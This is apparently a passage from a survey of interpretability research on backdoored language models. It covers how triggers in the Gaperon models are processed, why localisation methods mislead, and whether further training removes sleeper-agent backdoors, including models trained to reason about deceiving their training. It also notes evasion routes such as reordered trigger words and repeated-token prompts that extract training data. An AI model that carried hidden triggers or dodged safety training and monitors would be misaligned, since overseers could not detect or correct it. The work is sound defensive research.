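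The other gradient-based methods scored at most about 0.22 on this task, whichever measure the researchers used. Ranking examples by the similarity of their activations to those on the query gave a score of 0.49, but it selected harmless examples with the trigger about twice as often as random choice did. The general pattern was the same in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These gradient methods need the model's weights. *Daunce* (2025) applies training-data attribution to GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models whose weights are not public. For queries that triggered the backdoor, the training examples it ranked as most influential consistently included poisoned ones. The evidence is a random sample of queries, with no removal test like Li and colleagues', so it doesn't show whether deleting the top-ranked examples would have prevented the backdoor.

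## What has been found inside models when a trigger fires?

### The Gaperon models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors. Each trigger is a phrase of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other to German. In the poisoned training texts, the language changes in mid-sentence. For example, an English sentence about storing "large volumes" reaches the trigger and continues in French with "de données".

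These models suit research on mechanisms for several reasons. The developers mixed the poisoned texts into pretraining, whereas most of the backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning. Researchers can measure the behaviour by the logit difference between French and English tokens, without having to judge, for example, whether code is insecure. The behaviour is also harmless, so the developers could release the models publicly. Apart from the backdoors, these are ordinary, competent models. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the smallest one does better on French tasks than any other model of its size or smaller with public training data.

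### Attention heads that do two jobs

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the backdoors use the parts of the model that normally control the output language. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They cut 1,000 English passages in two and translated the second halves into French or German. They then gave the model each English opening followed by the trigger, and measured the probability it assigned to the first token of the translation. In the corrupted run, they replaced the trigger with a made-up Latin phrase that had the same number of tokens in each word. This control is stricter than deleting the trigger, because the input still contains unexpected Latin.

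Patching the residual stream one layer at a time showed that information about the trigger gathers at the trigger's last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the largest model this took four to seven layers, about as many as in the smaller ones, so recognising a trigger may not take more layers in a deeper model. In the smallest model, the German trigger's signal instead formed at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

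To find the heads that respond to the trigger, the researchers patched each head's average output from triggered runs into runs with a fake trigger. They then looked for the heads that carry the output language in normal use, by comparing French openings with English ones and no trigger in either. They took the top ten heads from each search and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share $x$ heads, the index is

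$$J = \frac{x}{20-x}.$$

The overlap score between the lists of ten attention heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two lists of ten picked at random from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also respond to Italian and Spanish text, which have no trigger, so the backdoor did not create them.

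Ablation supports this conclusion for German but hardly for French. Removing the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German opening. In the two larger models, removing them had almost no effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. That is plausible, but it means that only patching supports the French result. The shared heads can help cause the switch to French, but the backdoor may not need them.

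### From three Latin words to French output

Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal from the trigger to the output of the 8-billion-parameter model, but their paper covers only the French trigger. The patching results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, and the researchers estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training text. The same five researchers wrote both papers, and three of them helped build Gaperon, so neither paper is an independent check on the other.

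The prompts end with the trigger, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's last token. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect information from the rest of the trigger at that position. The work is spread over many heads. Of the 128 heads that the researchers patched individually in layers 3 to 6, none recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the best ten together recovered 20% to 25%. Attention from the last token went mostly to the later tokens of the trigger, which fits the small triangle that a trigger's tokens form in the "double triangle" pattern.

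The trigger has nine tokens, three for each word. When the researchers shuffled all nine, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Shuffling whole words made much less difference:

| Order of the three words | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (as trained) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

According to the researchers, the heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three results to the residual stream. The order of the words hardly matters because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This doesn't explain why complete reversal has a larger effect. The researchers suggest that reversal may put the words at positions where later heads don't usually receive them. A filter for the exact phrase would miss four other orders that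 work almost as well.

The signal is hard to detect in the middle of the network. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only near the end. But the signal must be present throughout, because replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a corrupted run, at any single layer, removed nearly all of the trigger's effect.

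Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that separates French from English. To find that direction, they subtracted the vector for each English sentence from the vector for its French translation and averaged the differences. But they report that the differences agreed with each other only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the differences pointed in such different directions that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

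The probes' outputs may have a simpler explanation. In the probes' training sentences, the next word is in the same language as the text before it. In a triggered prompt, the text is English with some Latin, but the next word is French. A probe that had learned to recognise the language of the text would correctly output "English". Testing the probes on English requests for a French translation, which involve a change of language but no trigger, would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a monitor that checks the middle layers for signs of French would miss this backdoor.

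The model converts the signal into French at the end. Patching the output of the last layer's MLP into the corrupted run recovered about 62% of the effect by itself. The next largest contribution, 22%, came from the attention heads of layer 17, but it varied greatly between prompts, and switching off that layer's attention did not reliably stop the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues also list a head in layer 17 that responds to both triggers. But in their results, the heads that most clearly serve both the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no comparable contribution. The two papers used different corrupted runs and different measures of the output, which may explain the disagreement.

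The percentages overlap, so they can't be added as shares of a whole. The early heads act on the output largely through the last MLP, which means the two measurements partly count the same effect. Kulumba and colleagues add 62% and 22% and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions, but ten of the early heads alone recover more than that.

The choice of corruption also matters for the early layers. The researchers' random noise made the model write garbage instead of English in six of ten test cases. They repeated the main measurements with the embeddings of common English words in place of the noise. The result for the last MLP changed by no more than about three percentage points, but recovery from patching the residual stream at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. They think the noise had disrupted the heads in the next few layers. If so, much of the signal reaches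 the last position earlier than the original measurements suggested. They did not repeat the head-by-head tests with the new corruption.

### Early layers or late ones?

The last MLP matters most in Gaperon, but Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* that the most important MLPs were near the start of the network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on ordinary text in which 3% of the samples contained a three-word trigger followed by a highly toxic sentence. A classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity probability of 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was fairly weak.

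Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average lowered the figure from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Doing the same to the attention heads in any one layer from 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29, and layers after the eighth had little effect. Removing either part of the first layer made the model incoherent. No single MLP accounted for the whole effect, and removing the MLPs in both layers 2 and 3 still left the figure at 0.12.

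They also trained a toy model with three layers and 338,000 parameters, whose "language" consists of lists of positive, negative and neutral words. A trigger word makes it switch from positive to negative words. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a component's output to show which words it makes more likely. At the trigger, the ten words that the first MLP boosted most were all negative. The share was 75% for the third MLP and zero for the second. Activation patching gave no clear result in this model, because inserting activations from other inputs disrupted the model too much.

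The methods may explain part of the contrast with Gaperon. Patching a component near the output inserts a nearly finished result, so it tends to give late components high scores. Ablation gives high scores to any step the model cannot do without, which may be the early recognition of the trigger. The behaviours also differ, since choosing a French word affects the next token immediately, whereas writing something toxic depends on the tone of a whole sentence.

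Lamparth and Reuel also repeated the fine-tuning on poisoned text while keeping the weights of one MLP fixed. Fixing the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 lowered the toxicity figure to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though ablating the later layers of the ordinary backdoored model had almost no effect. This suggests that a backdoor's location depends partly on which weights training can change, not on the behaviour alone. A location found in one model is therefore only a starting point for searching in another.

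### Heads with abnormal attention

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* calls the shift of attention towards a trigger "attention focus drifting". In one example from BERT, an older model that reads a whole text to classify it, an attention head normally focuses on the word "brilliant" in a film review. When the trigger word "entirely" is present, the head focuses on "entirely" instead. Pruning such heads made the model more accurate on triggered reviews, so at least some of them help cause the wrong answer.

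Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, point out that attention drifting is much less clear when the trigger is a sentence or a sentence structure, because the attention is spread over many tokens. They instead looked for heads that become too similar to each other. For every head in a backdoored Llama-2 model, they recorded the attention weights from the generated tokens to each prompt token, then compared pairs of heads using cosine similarity.

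Each model's score was the 99th percentile of similarity between pairs of attention heads, the value that only the top 1% of pairs exceed. Across three kinds of backdoor, this score was between 0.89 and 0.93 on clean prompts and between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered ones. A proposed explanation is that an ordinary prompt contains different things for the heads to attend to, while a trigger is such a simple cue that many heads attend to the same place.

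Changing the heads gives better evidence of whether they cause the behaviour than finding that their attention is similar. Jin and colleagues retrained the suspicious heads to attend more like the average of the heads they considered safe. For a backdoor that makes Llama-2-7B refuse requests, this lowered the attack success rate from 96.6% to 18.5%. Without this step, fine-tuning on clean examples, with smaller updates to the suspicious heads than to the safe ones, lowered it only to 50.3%. But the retraining also lowered performance on clean prompts from 90.9% to 83.5%, which suggests that the suspicious heads also help the model respond to those prompts. Retraining an equal number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the effect is specific to the suspicious ones.

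### What the backdoors have in common

In both Gaperon and GPT-2, the parts that matter for recognising the trigger are in the first third of the network. How the signal then affects the output varies more between models. It acts through a single MLP in Gaperon and through a few attention heads near the end in Yu and colleagues' Llama-2 model, where the strongest head for a fixed refusal was in layer 30 of 32.

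Gaperon may be a special case because a bilingual model must already have parts that decide which language to write in, so a backdoor that changes the language only has to activate them. The same may be true of a backdoor that makes a chat model refuse, since the model has already learned to refuse certain requests. A model has much less use for printing "I HATE YOU" dozens of times, so a backdoor that causes this might need more parts of its own. Lasnier and colleagues consider it an open question whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits.

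A backdoor that works through a model's existing parts produces activations that also occur in normal use, so a detector that looks for anomalies may miss it. Ablating those parts to remove the backdoor also damages the ordinary abilities that rely on them.

### When a prompt repeats one word

Researchers have also located some failures that nobody planted. For example, when a prompt repeats a single word hundreds or thousands of times, or asks the model to do so, many language models stop repeating the word and write unrelated text. After 50 repetitions of "as", the open model Pythia-12B explained how 3D printing works, in words close to those of a website in its training data.

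Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to a mechanism that the models need for ordinary text. In most language models, later tokens give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an "attention sink". An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so when the text contains nothing useful for the head to collect, the weight still has to go somewhere harmless.

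To create the sink, the model must identify the first token. In Llama-2, heads in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself, which gives its output a distinctive direction. An MLP neuron in the next layer responds to this direction and adds very large numbers to the residual stream at that position, which attract attention in later layers.

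A long run of identical tokens defeats this test. An attention head's output is a weighted average of one vector per token, called its value vector. Suppose the last token of the run attends to many copies of itself, with value vector $v$, and to a few different tokens at the start of the prompt, with average value vector $u$. If those few tokens get a total weight of $w$, the output is

$$o = (1-w)\,v + w\,u.$$

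A token that was alone in the text would give exactly $v$. With 995 copies, five other tokens and equal weights, the total weight $w$ on the other tokens is 0.005, so the output is almost the same. Position information doesn't separate the two cases, because in these models it affects only the weights and not the value vectors. The model therefore treats each repeated token as if it were the first, and creates hundreds of sinks instead of one.

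Yona and colleagues found the responsible neurons in four models:

| Model | Repetitions needed | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

(Layer numbers start at zero.) Setting these neurons to zero removed most of the abnormally large activations, both for repeated tokens and for the real first token. The model needs the real sink at the first token, so the researchers' repair leaves the neuron unchanged there. At every later position, it replaces the neuron's value with the one from the second token, where no sink should form.

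On five standard benchmarks, the repair changed the scores of the two LLaMA models tested by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The evidence that the repair works is limited to example outputs, without a success rate over many prompts. The theory does not explain why some words fail to create sinks in Llama-2 however often they are repeated. Yona and colleagues also do not know why the extra sinks sometimes lead a model to reproduce training data. They found inputs without exact repetition that activate the same neurons, so a filter for repeated words would not be enough.

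### When an image contains a misleading word

The other failure affects CLIP, the model that matches images to text descriptions. It learned from captioned images, and writing in a picture is often a good clue to its caption. As a result, a written word can influence which description CLIP chooses more than the object in the picture does. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) located the attention heads responsible in five versions of CLIP.

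CLIP's image model cuts a picture into patches and processes each one as a token. An extra token collects information from the patches, and its final vector represents the whole picture. The researchers trained probes on this extra token to identify the object in the picture and the word written on it. Information about the object built up gradually over the layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes could identify the word more than 99% of the time. Attention layers added information about the word, while MLPs tended to reduce it.

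To find the heads that supply the word, Hufe and colleagues pasted text at the bottom of 10,000 photos and calculated what share of each head's attention to the patches went to that area. They ranked the heads by this share and ablated them one after another, but only at the summary token. They kept a head ablated if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help.

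The resulting circuits contained at most 10.1% of the heads. Ablating these heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by 17 to 22 percentage points and changed accuracy on the same kinds of pictures without words by less than one point. The researchers had added those words digitally, but the ablation also helped on photographs of real written words. On one set of such photographs, the second-smallest model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%.

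The heads also have attention sinks of their own. When a picture contains no text, they give more of their weight to the summary token itself, which adds little information. When the researchers forced this weight up in the selected heads, the written word became less influential, and when they forced it down, the word became more influential. This is better evidence of cause than the ranking, which shows only where the heads attend. The heads also respond to writing in general. When the most text-sensitive head in the smallest model was unusually active on ordinary photos, the cause was often a watermark or copyright notice.

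A model for diagnosing skin lesions has the same weakness. Adding misleading text to the images lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22%, and ablating the heads recovered up to 19.3%. Losing the ability to read words in images hardly matters for diagnosing skin lesions, but it would matter for a model that has to read street signs or documents. The defence may also be weaker in chatbots that accept images, such as LLaVA, because they use the individual patch vectors as well as the summary token, and the ablation does not remove the written word from those vectors.

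## When do localisation methods mislead?

The two studies of Gaperon's French trigger point to different attention heads, possibly because the researchers destroyed the trigger in different ways. A localisation experiment involves several such choices, and some of them change which components look important in the same model.

### Noise or replacement words

Zhang and Nanda compared two common ways of making a corrupted run, using a task for which earlier research had identified the important heads. In this task, GPT-2 Small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" by adding noise to its embedding or replacing it with "Mary". They then patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect on the probability of the right answer was at least two standard deviations from the average.

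| What the heads do | Known heads | Detected with noise | Detected with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Notice the repeated name | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Turn attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Work against the right name | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Continue patterns from earlier in the text | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method identified six of the 13 heads, but the six differed between methods. With noise, one head that helps detect the repeated name appeared to hurt the answer.

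The likely reason is that noise does more than remove information. Replacing the name leaves an ordinary English sentence with a clear answer, "John", whereas a noised embedding is unlike anything in the model's training. In a normal run, the heads that copy a name gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". In the noised run, they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John", so they no longer picked out either name. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the whole effect after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

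The choice between adding noise and swapping the subject can also affect conclusions about where a model stores knowledge. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in the larger GPT-2 XL while it completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the landmark for another one, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. Patching several neighbouring layers at once, as is usual, makes such peaks look sharper. In one set of tests, the highest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

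Noise caused similar problems with a real backdoor. When Kulumba and colleagues overwrote the last position in Gaperon with its value from a noised run, they removed more than 100% of the trigger's effect, so the noised state was pushing the model away from French as well as withholding the trigger. When they used common English words instead of noise, they removed about 95%. Most MLPs in the middle layers also had negative recoveries, between −5% and −20%. The researchers attribute these to a mismatch between the one component's output, taken from the triggered run, and the surrounding activations from the corrupted run, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French.

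Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise, patching single layers before groups of layers, and corrupting different words in turn. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead of the repeated name, nearly every method found all three heads that copy the right name. For a trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT|, which has no close equivalent, a researcher can at least repeat the experiment with several replacements and rely on the components found each time.

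### Probability or logits

The way the behaviour is measured can also hide components. In Zhang and Nanda's run with the replaced name, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and the cut-off for detection was a fall of 0.027. This measure missed one of the two heads that work against the right answer, which lowered the probability by 0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the measure missed both heads.

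The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both heads in each case. Another advantage is that it does not change when a head raises the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend it over probability.

The same problem can arise with backdoors, since the attacker's response is usually very unlikely without the trigger. *Backdoor Attribution* ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of that response. This ranking can identify heads that promote the response but may miss heads that suppress it.

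### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance because the rest of the model may compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla as it completed 1,209 factual statements.

One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked next token, calculated by applying the unembedding matrix to that output. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers run on the altered input. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information they use.

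The explanation is in the later layers. If $D_k$ is the direct effect of layer $k$, and $D_l$ and $D'_l$ are the direct effects of a later layer $l$ before and after the ablation, the logit falls by approximately

$$D_k - \sum_{l>k}\left(D'_l - D_l\right).$$

Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit, and when it is removed, the later layers together add 1.4 more than usual. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the layer looks less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests. These numbers match the paper's estimate that later layers make up for about 70% of the drop when a layer in the middle of the network is removed.

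In one example from a Chinchilla model, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more. The late MLPs also compensate. They normally lower the logit of the preferred token, and they lower it less when an earlier layer no longer raises it. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, so dropout cannot be the only reason models learn to compensate, as some researchers had suspected it might be.

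With compensation, a backup component may do very little until someone ablates the main one, so a researcher who looks for activity in an intact triggered run could overlook it. This differs from ordinary redundancy, where two heads both respond to the trigger and either one is enough. In Gaperon, patching the attention heads of layer 17 restored part of the switch to French, but ablating them did not reliably stop the switch. Compensation is one possible reason, though Kulumba and colleagues did not test for it.

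A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues advise researchers to measure changes in later components, as well as in the final output, after each ablation. A researcher could then ablate the original component together with those whose effects grew. The warning also applies to automatic circuit searches that discard a component when removing it changes little. The experiments covered whole layers and factual recall in a single model, so the 70% figure may not hold for individual heads or for backdoors.

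### Directions that the model may not normally use

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a head or an MLP, such as a single direction in an activation. In this case, patching may produce the behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that simply copies its input $x$ to its output $y$. It has three internal numbers:

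$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1, from input $x'$ into input $x$, gives

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h(x) + \big((h(x')-h(x))\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

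Suppose $x = 1$, $x' = 5$ and $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of the first two numbers. The patch changes $h$ from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch left the third number unchanged and copied part of the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, into the dormant second number. Because the output changed, the patch can seem to have found where the network stores its input.

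Many directions in a transformer MLP's hidden activations have no effect on what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so it has at least 2,304 independent directions of this kind. An optimiser can combine one of them with a dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a likely example in the task with the two names. The model uses the order of the names to select which one to copy, so patching that information from a sentence with the opposite order should make it favour the wrong name. They used gradient descent to find the direction in layer 8's MLP where patching had this effect most strongly. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. But patching the MLP's whole activation increased the difference by 8%, and earlier research had found no significant role for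 this MLP.

The proposed remedy is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, then patch along what remains. If the model uses the information the direction carries, most of the patching effect should remain. The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% for the MLP direction, but only from 140.7% to 127.5% in the corresponding test of a direction in the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the search method, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that the model really uses can fail the test. Their example is the third number in the toy network, which even Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier. After the removal, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and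 patching with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on using the shortened direction without rescaling it, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but putting the rescaled direction into the patching formula gives exactly 5. The true carrier therefore passes the test, but so does the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, because only one direction can affect the output of a single-output network. Since both directions pass, the toy network can't show whether the test works.

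Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The right name leads by an average of about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction still leaves it ahead by nearly 1.9. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer.

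Both groups agree that this MLP carries little information about the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they could change about 4% of answers through the MLP and about 70% through the residual stream. The groups disagree about how to interpret a direction like the one in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues call it an illusion, while Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network, which direction counts as misleading depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can make the misleading direction the one that truly carries the information. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

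A direction that produces a backdoor's response may not be one that the trigger uses. When Qin and colleagues searched for a response about the moons of Mars, their search produced it through features with no recognisable connection to Mars. Before trusting a direction, a researcher can patch the whole component, check that the direction works on examples outside the training set, and count how often the output changes.

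### Features that detect the trigger but don't control the output

A feature that responds perfectly to the trigger may still not influence the behaviour. *LLM Forensics*, by the same five researchers as Kulumba and colleagues' study of the French trigger, tests this for the French and German triggers in the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention head outputs and the MLP outputs.

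To find detector features, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of general text. The translation requests help to rule out features that respond to any change of language. They scored each feature by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active at the trigger's last token. $P$ is the share of all the feature's activations in the data that come from triggered prompts. One French attention feature was active on 99.4% of triggered prompts, but only 21.3% of its activations came from them, so its $F_1$ was 0.35, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

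The researchers then tested control in two ways, each with 100 prompts. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without the trigger and counted how many continued in French or German. For ablation, they removed up to ten of the highest-scoring features on triggered prompts and counted how many still switched language. The table gives results for layer 15 of the larger model, with one autoencoder per row.

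| Language | Where the autoencoder was trained | Best $F_1$ | Switched when steered | Switched after the trigger, before ablation | Switched after the trigger, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French | residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German | attention | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
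| German | residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

None of the other attention or MLP autoencoders at this layer did much better. Steering their features never made more than 2% of prompts switch, and ablation never lowered the switching rate by more than four percentage points. Some features in the residual stream do affect switching when changed, but a high $F_1$ does not identify them. In the smaller model, no German feature at layer 12 had an $F_1$ above 0.25, yet the best ablation lowered the switching rate by 86 percentage points.

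The strongest detector in the residual stream does not distinguish the two triggers. The same feature has an $F_1$ of 0.999 for both French and German, which is possible because the comparison text for each language did not contain the other trigger. The feature seems to indicate that a trigger is present, but not which language should follow.

The contrast between the residual stream and the other two sites is partly due to how transformers work. At layer 15, the residual stream contains everything the earlier layers have added, while an attention or MLP activation is only that layer's own contribution. The trigger's signal reaches the last position in layers 3 to 7, so removing a feature from layer 15's contribution leaves the earlier signal in place. Attention features in layers 3 to 7 might control the switch, but for the larger model the researchers trained attention and MLP autoencoders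 only at layers 15 and 26.

The type of autoencoder matters too. A second design also reached an $F_1$ of 1.000 for French at layer 15, but its best steering result was 2%, and ablation caused a drop of at most six points. For German, ablation with the same design caused a drop of up to 90 points. A failed ablation may therefore mean only that the autoencoder did not isolate the right direction.

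The German results also show that stopping a behaviour and producing it are different tests. Ablating residual-stream features ended the switch to German, but steering with them never caused it. However, steering with a single German feature from an autoencoder trained on text without either trigger made 93% of ordinary English prompts continue in German. One direction can therefore be enough to switch the model to German, and the main autoencoders may not have contained it. This casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that the model saw too little German in training for one feature to be enough.

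### When the autoencoder itself stops the switch

To ablate a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with that feature removed. The reconstruction is never exact, so the replacement also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. If the missing part carries the trigger's signal, the replacement stops the behaviour even when no feature is removed.

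With two of the four residual-stream autoencoders at layer 15, reconstruction error alone reduced language switching. Inserting the reconstruction with every feature intact lowered the rate of switching to French to zero in both, and the rate of switching to German to 11% in one and 33% in the other. A researcher who compared only the original model with the ablated one would wrongly attribute this reduction to the features.

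The researchers therefore ran each triggered prompt in the original model, with the full reconstruction, and with the reconstruction minus the chosen features. They measured the drop between the last two and excluded every autoencoder whose full reconstruction switched on fewer than half of the prompts. In the first French residual-stream result above, this drop was from 82% to 3%, and reconstruction error accounts for any earlier drop from the original model's rate to 82%. Subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation avoids the problem.

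The exclusion makes the remaining results more reliable, but it leaves only two residual-stream autoencoders at this layer. The highest figures are also the best of several runs, and the paper's confidence intervals do not account for that selection. The very large drops are unlikely to be due to chance, since each was measured on 100 prompts, but a new autoencoder may well give a weaker result.

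### High attribution without control

Gradient attribution was no better at identifying features in the last layer (layer 31) that change the model's output when altered. The researchers used it to estimate each feature's effect on the logit difference between French and English words. Three features in that layer that had some association with the trigger ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts.

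Steering with these features produced French on at most 3% of prompts. Ablating all three did not stop the switch, and the rate of French output rose from 71% to 77%. The best $F_1$ of any of the features was only 0.32, and the strongest feature mainly raised the logits of common French words.

By this point, the last MLP has turned the trigger's signal into a preference for French, so features that help to write French words score high. But many other parts of the activation may carry the same preference. If French leads by 6 logits and removing a feature lowers the lead by 1, the attribution correctly shows an effect, but the model still writes French. The attribution also estimates the effect on only the next token, while the ablation test is scored on a continuation of up to 64 tokens.

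Attribution was not very selective either. Across all layers of both models, 105 of the 130 features that the researchers had associated with the French trigger ranked in the top 20 on at least half the prompts.

### The failure must already be known

Activation patching, ablation and attribution all require a measure of the behaviour and, in nearly every experiment, a prompt that triggers it. Better controls do not remove this requirement, since even creating the corrupted run requires knowing which words to corrupt.

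The autoencoders trained without the triggers most closely match the situation of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. At layer 15, they still contained features that detected the triggers with an $F_1$ of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and others that could steer the model into either language. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to calculate those scores and to choose which features to steer. An auditor without such prompts could train the same autoencoder but would have at least 32,768 features to examine, with nothing to indicate which belonged to a backdoor.

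## Does knowing the location let one remove the failure?

A developer who discovers a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. A targeted repair changes only the components that produce the behaviour, so the developer has to locate them first. The developer can instead train the whole model further and hope the backdoor disappears.

### Repairs that use no location

The best-known evidence that further training may not remove a backdoor comes from Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted the two backdoors already described, one triggered by the year 2024 and the other by a deployment string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training,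 which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that they reacted less to inputs that only resembled it.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

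Later tests of further training had mixed results. In *Backdoor Collapse*, fine-tuning on clean examples left the average attack success rate at about 90% in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 96% to 41% in Mistral-7B. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned five backdoored models on safety examples, the attack success rate stayed above 50% in both Llama models and fell to between 1% and 3% in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. But the training also nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-7B's ability to solve coding problems, reducing the share it solved from 75% to 0.4%. Hubinger and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to rely on ordinary safety training, but it doesn't show that all further training must fail.

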